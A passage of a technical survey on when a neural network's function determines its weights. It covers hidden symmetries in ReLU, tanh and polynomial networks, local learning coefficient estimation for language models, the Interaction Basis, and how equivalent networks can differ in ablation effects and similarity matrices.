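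- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later layer flattens a region that earlier neurons had shaped, and erases their contribution.
- The activations that reach a neuron all lie in a flat subset of the available space. We can then tilt the neuron's boundary around its intersection with that subset.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of randomly initialized networks to see how common hidden symmetries are. This quantity, introduced in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022), counts the independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. A network has a continuous hidden symmetry if its functional dimension is below the maximum that rescaling allows. For 5,000 initializations of each architecture, Grigsby and colleagues computed gradients of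 the output at many random inputs and took the rank of the resulting matrix. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum. The input dimension equals the width of the hidden layers, and depth counts the output layer.

| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries were much more common in deeper networks, and were less common in wider ones only when the number of inputs grew with the width. When Grigsby and colleagues kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with the maximum functional dimension fell slightly. They suggest that neurons in deeper networks are more likely to stay off or to have their effects erased, while two folds are more likely to cross in higher dimensions. The functional dimensions often clustered at values separated by the width of the network.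 The third or fourth mechanism may be responsible for this, since a neuron that never activates should lower the functional dimension by twice the width, and a pair that is never active together should lower it by one.

These were small, untrained networks. The sampled rank can also be lower than the true functional dimension, which would make hidden symmetries look more common than they are. But the test can't detect discrete alternatives, such as the two versions of the ramp.

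Grillo and Montúfar show that deep ReLU networks, unlike tanh networks, can have further equivalent weights even when no neuron is unnecessary. They take a network with at least two hidden layers and give two neurons in the last hidden layer positive input weights and biases. Since the incoming activations are never negative, both neurons are always on and act linearly. We can then multiply their input weights and biases by any 2 × 2 matrix M close to the identity, and their output weights by M⁻¹, without changing the function, as in an attention head. M has four free numbers, and ordinary rescaling accounts for two of them, which leaves two new dimensions of equivalent weights.

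The two neurons are still necessary. The functions that such networks compute form a set with only two fewer dimensions than the set of all functions the architecture can compute. Removing even one neuron from the architecture lowers the dimension of that larger set by at least three, so a narrower network cannot compute most of the functions that such networks compute. The construction requires at least four neurons in the last hidden layer and at least two in every other layer, including the output. It works throughout an open set of parameters, so irreducibility does not guarantee identifiability for ReLU networks, and the exceptions are not limited to rare choices of parameters.

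In special cases the function does not even determine which layer does what. Grillo and Montúfar give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂))

This function has three folds that meet at one point. They give three networks that compute it, each with a different fold coming from the first layer. At the input (3, 0.5), one network has first-layer activations 3 and 0.5 and second-layer activations 1.5 and 1, and outputs −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. Another has first-layer activations 1.5 and 0 and a single second-layer activation of 0.5, which it multiplies by −1 to get the same output. For generic weights, this ambiguity about which fold comes from the first layer can't arise at a visible crossing of folds, because the fold that bends there comes from the later layer.

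Gegenfurtner and colleagues find all the equivalent weights for generic ReLU networks with three layers of weights and a bottleneck architecture. If some second-layer neuron is active anywhere on a first-layer fold, every generic equivalent network must have the same fold in its first layer. If none is active there, the fold doesn't appear in the network's output, and it may be possible to move it without changing the function. They also construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not, so checking each pair separately can miss some of the network's equivalent weights.

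### Polynomial networks and attention

Polynomial networks use a power, σ(t) = tʳ, as their activation. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) notes that we can rescale their neurons by negative factors as well as positive ones. Squares allow much more than that:

x² + y² = ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)²

If two neurons square their inputs and their sum is x² + y², any rotation of x and y gives another pair with the same sum. If the neurons cube their inputs instead, no other pair computes x³ + y³, apart from reordering and rescaling. According to Grillo and Montúfar, recent work proves that deep polynomial networks are identifiable up to permutation and scaling for generic weights if the degree is high enough. They add that if one generic setting of a polynomial network's weights is identifiable, all generic settings are. A ReLU architecture, by contrast, can have open sets of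 identifiable weights and open sets of non-identifiable ones.

For a single attention layer, the theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues described earlier shows that the function determines the weights apart from these symmetries, provided its rank conditions hold. Results for whole transformers are weaker. Kozyra and Bronstein prove that every relabelling their software finds in a supported model preserves the function, but they say that other transformations may preserve it too.

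### Recovering a network's neurons

If a function determines the weights, we should be able to work them out from inputs and outputs alone. Grigsby and colleagues cite several methods from 2019 and 2020 that do this for certain ReLU networks using the geometry of their folds. Rolnick and Kording's method includes a uniqueness proof. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the proof compares only networks that satisfy its geometric conditions, and that it does not determine which way the neurons in the last hidden layer face, as in the ramp example.

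Expand-and-Cluster, a method by Martinelli and colleagues, recovers the neurons of a target network by training several wider networks to imitate its outputs. Each imitator has more neurons than it needs, so it should contain at least one copy of every target neuron, along with surplus neurons whose effects vanish or cancel. The copies should have the same input weights in every imitator, up to sign or scale, while those of the surplus neurons need not match. The method therefore clusters the input weights from all the imitators, keeps the clusters that recur and merges each one into a single neuron. In tests on small target networks with known weights, it recovered those weights with few neurons left over. This depends on near-perfect imitation, since a network with a noticeable error is not equivalent to the target and might use other neurons.

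### Do the conditions hold in large trained models?

Some of the conditions are easy to meet. Phuong and Lampert show that a ReLU network with weights drawn from a continuous distribution avoids their degenerate cases with probability one. As with attention, training could create exceptions, but exact duplicates or cancellations would be surprising in a model with real-valued weights.

A bigger obstacle is that none of these theorems covers a complete language model with attention, normalization, residual connections and smooth activations. GELU satisfies GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so a GELU layer can have the same kind of ambiguity as the ramp. The proofs for tanh and ReLU also assume that two networks agree on a continuous region of inputs, but a language model receives sequences of tokens, and there are only finitely many up to any given length.

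One result does apply to trained language models, but only at their last step. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* compares two models that compute their output scores by multiplying a final hidden vector of length d by a readout matrix. Suppose both matrices have rank d and the first model's hidden vectors span all d dimensions. If the two models give the same scores on every input, a single invertible matrix converts one model's final hidden vectors into the other's. This holds however much the models' earlier layers differ, so it doesn't constrain the weights in those layers.

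Exact equality is also a fragile condition. Consider two tanh networks:

g(x) = 1000·tanh(1.001x) − 1000·tanh(x)

h(x) = 500·tanh(1.002x) − 500·tanh(x)

Both networks are irreducible, so by Sussmann's theorem each is the only two-neuron network that computes exactly its function, up to the order and signs of its neurons. Their outputs differ by less than 0.0004 at every input, but their output weights differ by 500. In a trained model, near-duplicates like these could leave the weights almost as undetermined as true duplicates would.

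## How much can a trained network's weights move without changing what it does?

The near-duplicate tanh networks g and h have very different weights and almost identical outputs, so a list of exactly equivalent weights can badly understate how much a network's weights can change with little effect on its outputs. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, measures this freedom using the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss stays within a small tolerance. The measure is how quickly that volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero.

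### The volume of low-loss settings

Suppose a parameter setting θ* is a local minimum of the loss L, averaged over the whole data distribution. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings θ with L(θ) − L(θ*) < ε. Watanabe proved that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. Watanabe's original learning coefficient λ describes the whole parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the definition to the neighbourhood of one minimum, which gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with tanh or GELU activations can meet this condition, but it may fail for ReLU.

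If m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a setting that is good enough. A smaller λ leaves the weights more room to move. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, where the data determine every parameter, λ is d/2, so people often read 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

Four simple losses show how λ behaves. The table gives the size of each low-loss region when every parameter lies between −1 and 1. The last column refers to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss at the minimum.

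| Loss | Size of the region | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 | λ | Half the Hessian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | πε | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 4√ε − ε | 0.39 | 0.040 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0 |
| u²v² | 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 0 |

For u² + v², the region is a disc of radius √ε. Both parameters matter, and λ is half their number.

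The loss (u + v)² describes the split neuron from the first section, whose two copies had output weights 3 and −1. If we change these to 3 + u and −1 + v, the output depends only on u + v. The low-loss region is a strip along the line u + v = 0, with a width proportional to √ε.

When a neuron squares its input and its trained input weight is zero, changing that weight to w makes the activation (wx)², so the squared error grows like w⁴. A loss of w⁴ is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4).

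Near u = v = 0, a spare tanh neuron u·tanh(vx) outputs about uvx, so its loss can be modeled as u²v². This loss is zero when either weight is zero, so the zero-loss settings form a cross. Within the square |u|, |v| ≤ 1, the loss is below ε where |uv| < δ, with δ = √ε. In the quarter where both weights are positive, every v is allowed when u is below δ, which contributes an area of δ. When u is between δ and 1, v can go up to δ/u, which adds δ·ln(1/δ). The total area over all four quarters is 4δ(1 + ln(1/δ)), so λ is 1/2 and, because of the logarithm, m is 2.

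Harder cases need a change of coordinates. A 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume element gains a factor of u_j^(h_j) for each coordinate. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For example, substituting v = us turns u² + v² into u²(1 + s²) and the area element into |u| du ds. So k = 1 and h = 1 for u, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

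### Why curvature is not enough

Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on λ, and it equals λ when each relevant direction adds a quadratic term to the loss and the others have no effect. For w⁴ and u²v², every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the Hessian has rank 0 and the bound is 0. But moving w away from zero still raises the loss, though more slowly than a quadratic would. With u²v², changing either u or v alone from the origin leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both raises it, so the two flat directions provide only one free dimension.

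The symmetries give an upper bound on λ. If the settings with minimum loss include a smooth k-dimensional surface through θ*, the loss near θ* grows at most like the square of the distance from that surface. The low-loss region is then at least as large as a tube of radius proportional to √ε, so λ is at most (d − k)/2. For GPT-2 Small, the 1.47 million free dimensions counted earlier put this bound only about 737,000 below d/2, a reduction of a little over 1%. If the true λ of a language model is far below d/2, most of the difference must come from the particular values that training gave the weights.

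Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC. Such a change can stretch or squeeze volumes only by a bounded factor, which does not affect the exponent. Rescaling a ReLU neuron therefore changes the curvature of the loss but not the LLC, which is the same for all settings in the orbit of a smooth symmetry.

Equivalent weights can have different LLCs if no such symmetry connects them. Suppose a network computes uv²x and the correct output is always zero. The settings (u, v) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both compute the zero function. Near the first, the loss behaves like v⁴ and λ is 1/4, while near the second it behaves like u² and λ is 1/2. A later section discusses whether training tends to reach settings with a lower λ.

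A function can have a low λ without being simple. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁ and λ is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂ and λ is only 1/16, because w⁸ barely changes near zero and the squared error grows as w¹⁶.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

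Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The method of Lau and colleagues instead draws random parameter settings near θ* and measures how much higher their loss is on average. The probability density of each setting is proportional to

exp(−t · L(θ) − (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖²)

The number t controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ keeps the samples near θ*. The estimate is

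λ̂ = t · (average loss of the samples − L(θ*))

This works because of the volume law. If we ignore the γ term and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, then the excess ε of a sample's loss over the minimum has a probability density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·e^(−tε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, so multiplying the average excess by t gives λ.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters down the loss gradient for a small batch of data, pulls them back towards θ*, and adds random noise.

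They tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no activation function in between. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for these networks' learning coefficient, λ. For example, ten square matrices of width 1,000 have 10 million parameters, but if their product has full rank, λ is 500,000 rather than 5 million, because only the product's million entries matter and each counts for one half. In randomly generated networks with up to about 100 million parameters, the estimates closely followed the exact values, although a few sampling runs diverged and produced no estimate.

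Even there the sampler needed careful tuning for each range of network sizes:

- If its steps are too small or too few, it does not explore the whole low-loss region and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or the run diverges.
- If γ is too small, the samples can drift to a region with lower loss than θ*, which can make the estimate negative. If γ is too large, the pull towards θ* overwhelms the effect of the loss.
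- The early samples are unrepresentative, so Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each run.

For most other networks, there is no exact value to check estimates against. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists exact results for a few families of models, such as mixture models and restricted Boltzmann machines, and notes that the sampler in SGLD-based estimation is not guaranteed to converge. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper-bound formula for networks with analytic activations and one hidden layer (the "three-layer" networks of its title).

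### Estimates for language models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their estimates were in the hundreds, while half the parameter count ranges from 7 million to 3.45 billion. They list these "unrealistic" values among the problems with current practice.

The sampling settings may explain this. Urdshals and colleagues used t = 30, so an estimate of 150 means the samples' loss was on average 150/30 = 5 nats per token higher than the trained model's. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8 nats. So the samples must include many models that have lost much of what they learned in training, and the estimate also reflects weights that don't do the same thing as the original ones.

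In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found the same problem in Pythia-1B. At the usual localization strength, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the samples.

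They also give a formula for what the estimate would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. In the notation above, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · μ / (μ + γ/t)

to the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300, so γ/t = 10. A direction with curvature 10 would contribute 1/4, half of its full share, and one with curvature 0.1 only about 0.005. Even an ideal sampler would therefore mostly count steep directions and miss a large number of gentler constraints.

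The estimates may still be useful for comparing checkpoints of the same model. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer grids, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² of at least 0.98, after leaving out some checkpoints). Theory predicts this qualitatively, since a smaller low-loss region leaves less room for rounding errors. But for most of the models, the LLC estimate and the required grid fineness both rose steadily during training, so they could correlate strongly for other reasons.

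### From equal loss to similar behaviour

In May 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed adapting the LLC for interpretability. The ordinary LLC was unsuitable because networks with the same loss can compute different functions, trained networks are often not at a minimum of the loss, and the limit ε → 0 does not allow for differences too small to matter.

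The behavioral loss from the first section, which measures how far a network's outputs are from the original network's, solves the first two problems. Its minimum is at θ* even if training stopped early. Matching every output is stricter than matching the average loss, so the LLC of the behavioral loss is at least as high as that of the training loss.

For the third problem, they propose not to take the limit and instead to define the learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance:

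λ(ε) = ε · d(log V(ε))/dε

This is the slope of V(ε) on a plot where both axes are logarithmic. Their example is a loss with one parameter and a small constant c:

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

The quadratic and quartic terms are equal when w = ±c, where the loss is 2c⁴. When ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2. When ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4. The paper gives the threshold as c^(1/4) and the volume below it as 2√ε/c², but neither follows from the loss.

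A numerical check confirms the crossover at c⁴. If w is the positive value at which L(w) = ε, then V(ε) = 2w, and differentiating gives

λ(ε) = (c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²)

At w = c, λ(ε) is exactly 1/3. For c = 0.1, the crossover is at a loss of about 0.0001, whereas the printed threshold, c^(1/4), is about 0.56. At ε = 0.01, which is far below that threshold, w is about 0.31 and λ(ε) is about 0.26, so the quartic term already dominates.

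Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as 2λ(ε), computed from the behavioral loss. In the example, the count is 1 when the tolerance ε is very strict and 1/2 when it is looser. They conjecture that a description of a network would need this many parameters if it removed all the freedom in the weights and still reproduced the network's behavior to within ε. Any claim about how much of a network is redundant therefore also depends on ε.

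### Where the extra freedom comes from

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three features inside a network that create degenerate directions beyond the universal symmetries. They do not expect the list to be complete.

**Dependent activations.** Suppose that on every input in the dataset, one neuron's activation is a and another's is 2a. A neuron in the next layer with weights of 5 and 1 on them receives 5a + 2a = 7a. Weights of 3 and 2 give 3a + 4a, which is also 7a. The weights into each neuron in the next layer can be changed this way independently, so one linear dependence in a layer gives as many free dimensions as the next layer has neurons, such as 3,072 dimensions for 3,072 neurons.

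Activations in a real network are unlikely to be exactly linearly dependent, but approximate dependence has a similar effect. If the activations vary by only about 0.001 along some direction, a neuron's weight on that direction can change by 1 while the neuron's input changes by about 0.001. If later layers do not amplify the change, the behavioral loss rises by about a millionth.

**Dependent gradients.** Flat directions of the Hessian can also arise on the output side of a weight matrix. If small changes to the next layer's inputs in some direction don't affect the network's output on any example in the dataset, then changing the weights that write to that direction has no first-order effect either. This gives n flat directions if the matrix reads from a layer of n neurons. These directions are not always truly free, because larger changes may still affect the output. For example, when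 the squaring neuron's input weight w is zero, its gradient vanishes, but the loss rises like w⁴ as w moves away from zero.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the weight's input activation times the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron input it feeds. At θ*, the Hessian of the behavioral loss is, up to a constant factor, the average over the dataset of products of pairs of these weight derivatives. A linear dependence among the activations, or among the gradients with respect to the neuron inputs, therefore lowers the Hessian's rank.

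Two ReLU neurons are synchronized if they are on for the same examples in the dataset. When both are on they act linearly, so we can add a positive multiple of one neuron's input to the other's and adjust the output weights to compensate. Suppose the two neurons have inputs 2 and 4 and output weights 3 and 1, which gives 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. If we add half of the second neuron's input to the first, making it 4, and change the second output weight to −0.5, we still get 3·4 − 0.5·4 = 10. When both original inputs are negative, the mixed input is negative too, so both neurons stay off.

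A group of k synchronized neurons has up to k² free dimensions, including the k ordinary rescalings. The always-on neurons in Grillo and Montúfar's construction are a special case. Attention heads can also be synchronized, if they distribute attention in the same way throughout the dataset. Two synchronized heads of width 64 have up to 2·64² = 8,192 free dimensions beyond those that all attention heads have. These figures are upper limits because synchronized neurons or heads may also have dependent activations, and each free direction should be counted only once.

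Bushnaq and colleagues also argued that modular networks should tend to have lower LLCs. If two parts of a network do not interact, moving along a free direction in one cannot block a free direction in the other, the way it does on the cross of u²v². But they did not account for changes to the weights between the parts, and they accepted that a network might have better solutions that are not modular. The abstract of their 2024 workshop version does not include this argument.

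### Free on which data?

All three sources depend on the dataset. In the first example, the weights (5, 1) and (3, 2) give the next neuron the same input because the second activation is twice the first on every input in the dataset. If a new input gives activations of 1 and 0, the next neuron receives 5 with the original weights and 3 with the new ones. Similarly, a new input can switch on one of two synchronized neurons but not the other.

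When the dataset is small, nearly all directions in weight space look flat. The Hessian of the behavioral loss is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each output on each input. With 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs, its rank is at most 10,000. A network with a million parameters therefore has at least 990,000 flat directions, even if moving along them would change the outputs on other inputs. Researchers can deliberately use a small dataset to study how a model does one narrow task, but the resulting count of flat directions is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

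Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay, a common training technique that continually pulls the weights towards zero, reduces the problem. In the example, any weights w₁ and w₂ with w₁ + 2w₂ = 7 work equally well on the training data, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (1.4, 2.8). With these weights, changing the activations in the direction (2, −1), which never occurs in the data, has no effect, since 2·1.4 − 2.8 = 0. The network would then ignore variation that it never saw in training. This is plausible for weights that have fully settled, but weight decay only selects one member of the family and doesn't make the other members equivalent to it on new inputs.

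### A basis without these directions

The purpose of this theory was to find a better way to describe what a network does. Bushnaq and colleagues argued that weights that do not affect the output hide the structure of the computation, and that a description that stays the same when those weights change should be easier to interpret. They supported this with a construction for ReLU networks. For each free dimension that comes from dependent activations or synchronized neurons, one can choose coordinates in which at least one more pair of variables in neighbouring layers does not interact.

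For practical use they proposed the Interaction Basis, a new set of coordinates for the activations in each layer. The method first finds the directions in which the activations vary over the dataset, drops those with no variation and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then rotates the coordinates to line up with the directions that affect the final output most, and drops those with no effect. This removes the freedom that comes from dependent activations and gradients, but not the freedom that comes from synchronized ReLUs. In general the basis is unique apart from the signs of its axes, and any invertible linear change of the original activations leads to the same basis.

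In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that requires less computation and uses effects on the next layer instead of on the final output. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only the variation of the activations.

The first test was addition modulo 113. Small transformers often solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, so an ideal basis would have a separate direction for each wave. In five trained models, the results were mixed:

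- In the middle layer, about 14 of the PCA directions had no apparent effect on the output, compared with 3 in the new basis.
- The new basis always needed fewer interactions between directions to preserve 99.9% accuracy across the attention layer, but across the feed-forward layer this was true in only three of the five models.
- The directions were not consistently better at isolating single frequencies. The new basis had a clear advantage in one model and none in the other four.

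The new basis did better on small image classifiers. In each layer, one of its directions separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. In one model, setting the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network used the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions in the new basis tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found similar ones. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. The researchers could ablate 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis while raising the loss by no more than 0.1, and the new basis was only slightly better. They found no evidence of modules. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the interactions were consistently sparser than with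 PCA, but not sparse enough for the analysis they had hoped to do.

A basis can therefore be essentially unique and still be a poor guide to a network's mechanisms. The researchers suspect that the main problem was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Language models may instead represent many more features, with only a few active at a time, an arrangement called superposition. If so, no rotation could give each feature its own axis, even with every degenerate direction removed.

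## What differs inside two networks that compute the same function?

Removing a neuron can have different effects in two networks that give the same output on every input. In the running example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the output at x = 2 is 3. The first neuron contributes 4 and the second contributes −1, so removing the first lowers the output to −1 and removing the second raises it to 4.

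Swapping the neurons changes their positions but not these effects. Rescaling doesn't change the effects either. The rescaled first neuron has activation 8 and output weight ½, so it still contributes 4.

Splitting the first neuron changes the effects of removing individual neurons. If the two copies have output weights 1 and 1, removing either one lowers the output by 2. If the weights are 3 and −1, removing the first copy lowers the output by 6 and removing the second raises it by 2. If they are 1,000 and −998, removing the first lowers the output by 2,000 and removing the second raises it by 1,996. Removing both copies lowers the output by 4 in every case.

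Replacing an activation with its average over a dataset has the same effect before and after rescaling, because the average scales along with the activation, but replacing it with a fixed number can have a different effect. If we set the first neuron's activation to 1, the output at x = 2 becomes 2 − 1 = 1 in the original network and ½ − 1 = −½ in the rescaled one.

Networks without spare neurons can differ in this way too, if their ReLU neurons face opposite ways as in the earlier ramp example. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

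ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(−x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x)

Both sides are irreducible networks with three neurons. At x = 2, the neurons on the left have activations 3, 2 and 1, and removing the first one changes the output from 0 to −3. At the same input, all three neurons on the right are off, so removing any of them leaves the output at 0.

### Removing part of an attention head

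Removing a whole attention head has the same effect after any function-preserving change of basis inside it, because the head's output stays the same, but the effect of removing one coordinate of the head can change. In the earlier example, the original query (1, 2) and key (3, 0) have a dot product of 3, as do the rewritten query (3, 2) and key (3, −3). The first coordinate contributes 3 to the score in the original version and 9 in the rewritten one, so deleting it leaves a score of 0 in the original and −6 in the rewritten version.

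Kim works out how large this effect can become in LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. B has r columns and A has r rows, and some compression methods delete a column of B together with the matching row of A. If BA has rank r and r is at least 2, a change of basis that preserves BA can give the deleted piece any size from the smallest nonzero singular value of BA upwards.

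For example, suppose BA is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. For any number t, we can write BA as the sum of a piece with rows (1, t) and (0, 0) and a piece with rows (0, −t) and (0, 1). Deleting the first piece changes the output much more when t = 1,000 than when t = 0. The same algebra applies to the value coordinates of an attention head.

Even in a single network with fixed weights, ablation results depend on which directions in the activations are removed. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. For two of the tasks, they looked for one part of the activations whose removal harmed only the first task and another whose removal harmed only the second. In tanh networks, their index of this separation was 0.00 when they removed individual neurons.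 It rose to 0.37 when they removed directions found by rotating the activations, and to 0.47 when the directions no longer had to be perpendicular.

Some of that rise could come from having more directions to choose from, although Saha and colleagues tested the ablations on held-out data. A rotation is not a symmetry of a tanh layer, so they compared different interventions on one network, not the same intervention on equivalent networks. Their result still means that failing to find specialized neurons is weak evidence that a network has no specialized parts.

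### Which inputs look alike

Researchers often compare networks by asking which inputs produce similar activations. They take the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs and collect the results in a representational similarity matrix. Neuroscientists use such matrices to compare artificial networks with brain recordings.

Equivalent weights can give very different similarity matrices. In the running example, the activation vectors are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (2, 1) at x = 2, with dot product 2 and cosine 0.89. Rescaling the first neuron by 4 changes the vectors to (4, 0) and (8, 1), with dot product 32 and cosine 0.99. If we instead add an idle neuron ReLU(200 − 100x) with output weight 0, the vectors become (1, 0, 100) and (2, 1, 0), and the cosine falls to 0.01.

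Theiss and colleagues catalogue the rewritings that can cause such differences in a network with one hidden layer:

- **Changes to the order, scale or sign of neurons.** These are the universal symmetries described earlier.
- **Redundant neurons.** These include duplicates, groups of copies whose output weights cancel, and neurons with constant activation.
- **Mirrored neurons.** These have exactly opposite input weights and biases. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, σ(z) − σ(−z) is linear in z, so mirrored neurons can combine into a linear function that other neurons cancel. For sigmoid and tanh, σ(z) + σ(−z) is constant, so mirrored neurons can combine into a constant.

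They also classify the 20 nonlinear activation functions in JAX, a machine learning library. Nine behave like ReLU in this respect, six behave like sigmoid or tanh, and five have neither property.

For ReLU networks, we can test whether these rewritings connect two sets of weights. Since ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z, each neuron contributes a linear function and a fold along its boundary, where its input z is zero. For each boundary, we take the neurons that share it, multiply each one's output weight by the length of its vector of input weights and bias, and add up the results. The rewritings connect two networks exactly when these totals agree at every boundary and the leftover linear functions agree too. At the boundary x = 0, for example, the original network has a total of 1·2 = 2, the rescaled one has 4·½ = 2, and the split one has 3 − 1 = 2.

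Apart from reordering the neurons, every rewriting in the catalogue changes the activations only by scaling a neuron's activation, duplicating it, adding a new one, or reversing these operations. Splitting a neuron duplicates its activation, and adding an idle neuron adds a new one.

A boundary is essential if its total is not zero. Every ReLU network in the orbit must have at least one neuron at each essential boundary, but it may also have neurons elsewhere. The similarity matrix therefore has an essential part and an auxiliary part:

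HᵀH = Σ_ℓ γ_ℓ f_ℓ f_ℓᵀ + Σ_k γ_k u_k u_kᵀ

H contains the activations, with one row per neuron and one column per input. Each f_ℓ lists the activations across all inputs of a neuron at an essential boundary, and each u_k does the same for a constant neuron or one at a nonessential boundary. In ReLU networks, rescaling can give the coefficients γ any positive values. The function therefore determines some of the features that must be present, but not how strongly they affect the similarities or what else is present.

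Tanh networks have less freedom. They cannot be rescaled, so only duplication can change the relative weight of an existing feature. Every equivalent network that the catalogue covers also contains each neuron of the irreducible network, up to its sign.

### Six solutions to XOR

Theiss and colleagues looked for this freedom in networks trained on the XOR task, which is to detect whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, have different signs. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons from random starting points, and 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². These 296 fell into six types, with 25 to 88 networks in each.

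Three of the types depend only on the difference between the two inputs, and the other three only on their sum. After rescaling, all six give the same outputs on the four inputs in the data, but they are different functions on the rest of the plane.

We calculate similarity matrices for one network of each kind. The difference network has hidden neurons ReLU(u) and ReLU(u + √2), where u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The sum network's hidden neurons have the same form, but with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The last column of the table shows the difference network after we add the sum network's second neuron, with its activation multiplied by 3 and its output weight set to 0.

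| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Sum network | Difference network with idle neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The first two networks' similarities have a correlation of about −0.03. Adding the idle neuron to the difference network does not change the function it computes, but its new similarities have a correlation of only 0.08 with the original ones, so networks that compute the same function can have nearly unrelated similarity matrices. The new similarities also have a correlation of 0.99 with those of the sum network, which shows that nearly matching matrices can come from networks that compute different functions.

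### More neurons, more freedom

Wider networks have more room for auxiliary features. Theiss and colleagues choose a fixed reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings, and study the range of correlations that equivalent ReLU networks can have with it. They prove that this range grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit, which depends on the test inputs and the reference matrix but not on the function the network computes.

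The limiting range of correlations is especially wide when there are few test inputs compared with input dimensions. For up to 785 images of 784 pixels each, apart from special coincidences, equivalent networks can have correlations arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1 with any reference matrix. For P test inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are always enough to reach the full range. For 50 images, that is 1,224 extra neurons.

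These theorems show that such extreme networks can exist, but ordinary training might never produce them. The theorems still undermine one explanation for why different models often have similar representations, which is that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. Theiss and colleagues point out that people usually train larger models for harder tasks, so spare capacity may grow along with difficulty.

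### Choosing the smallest weights

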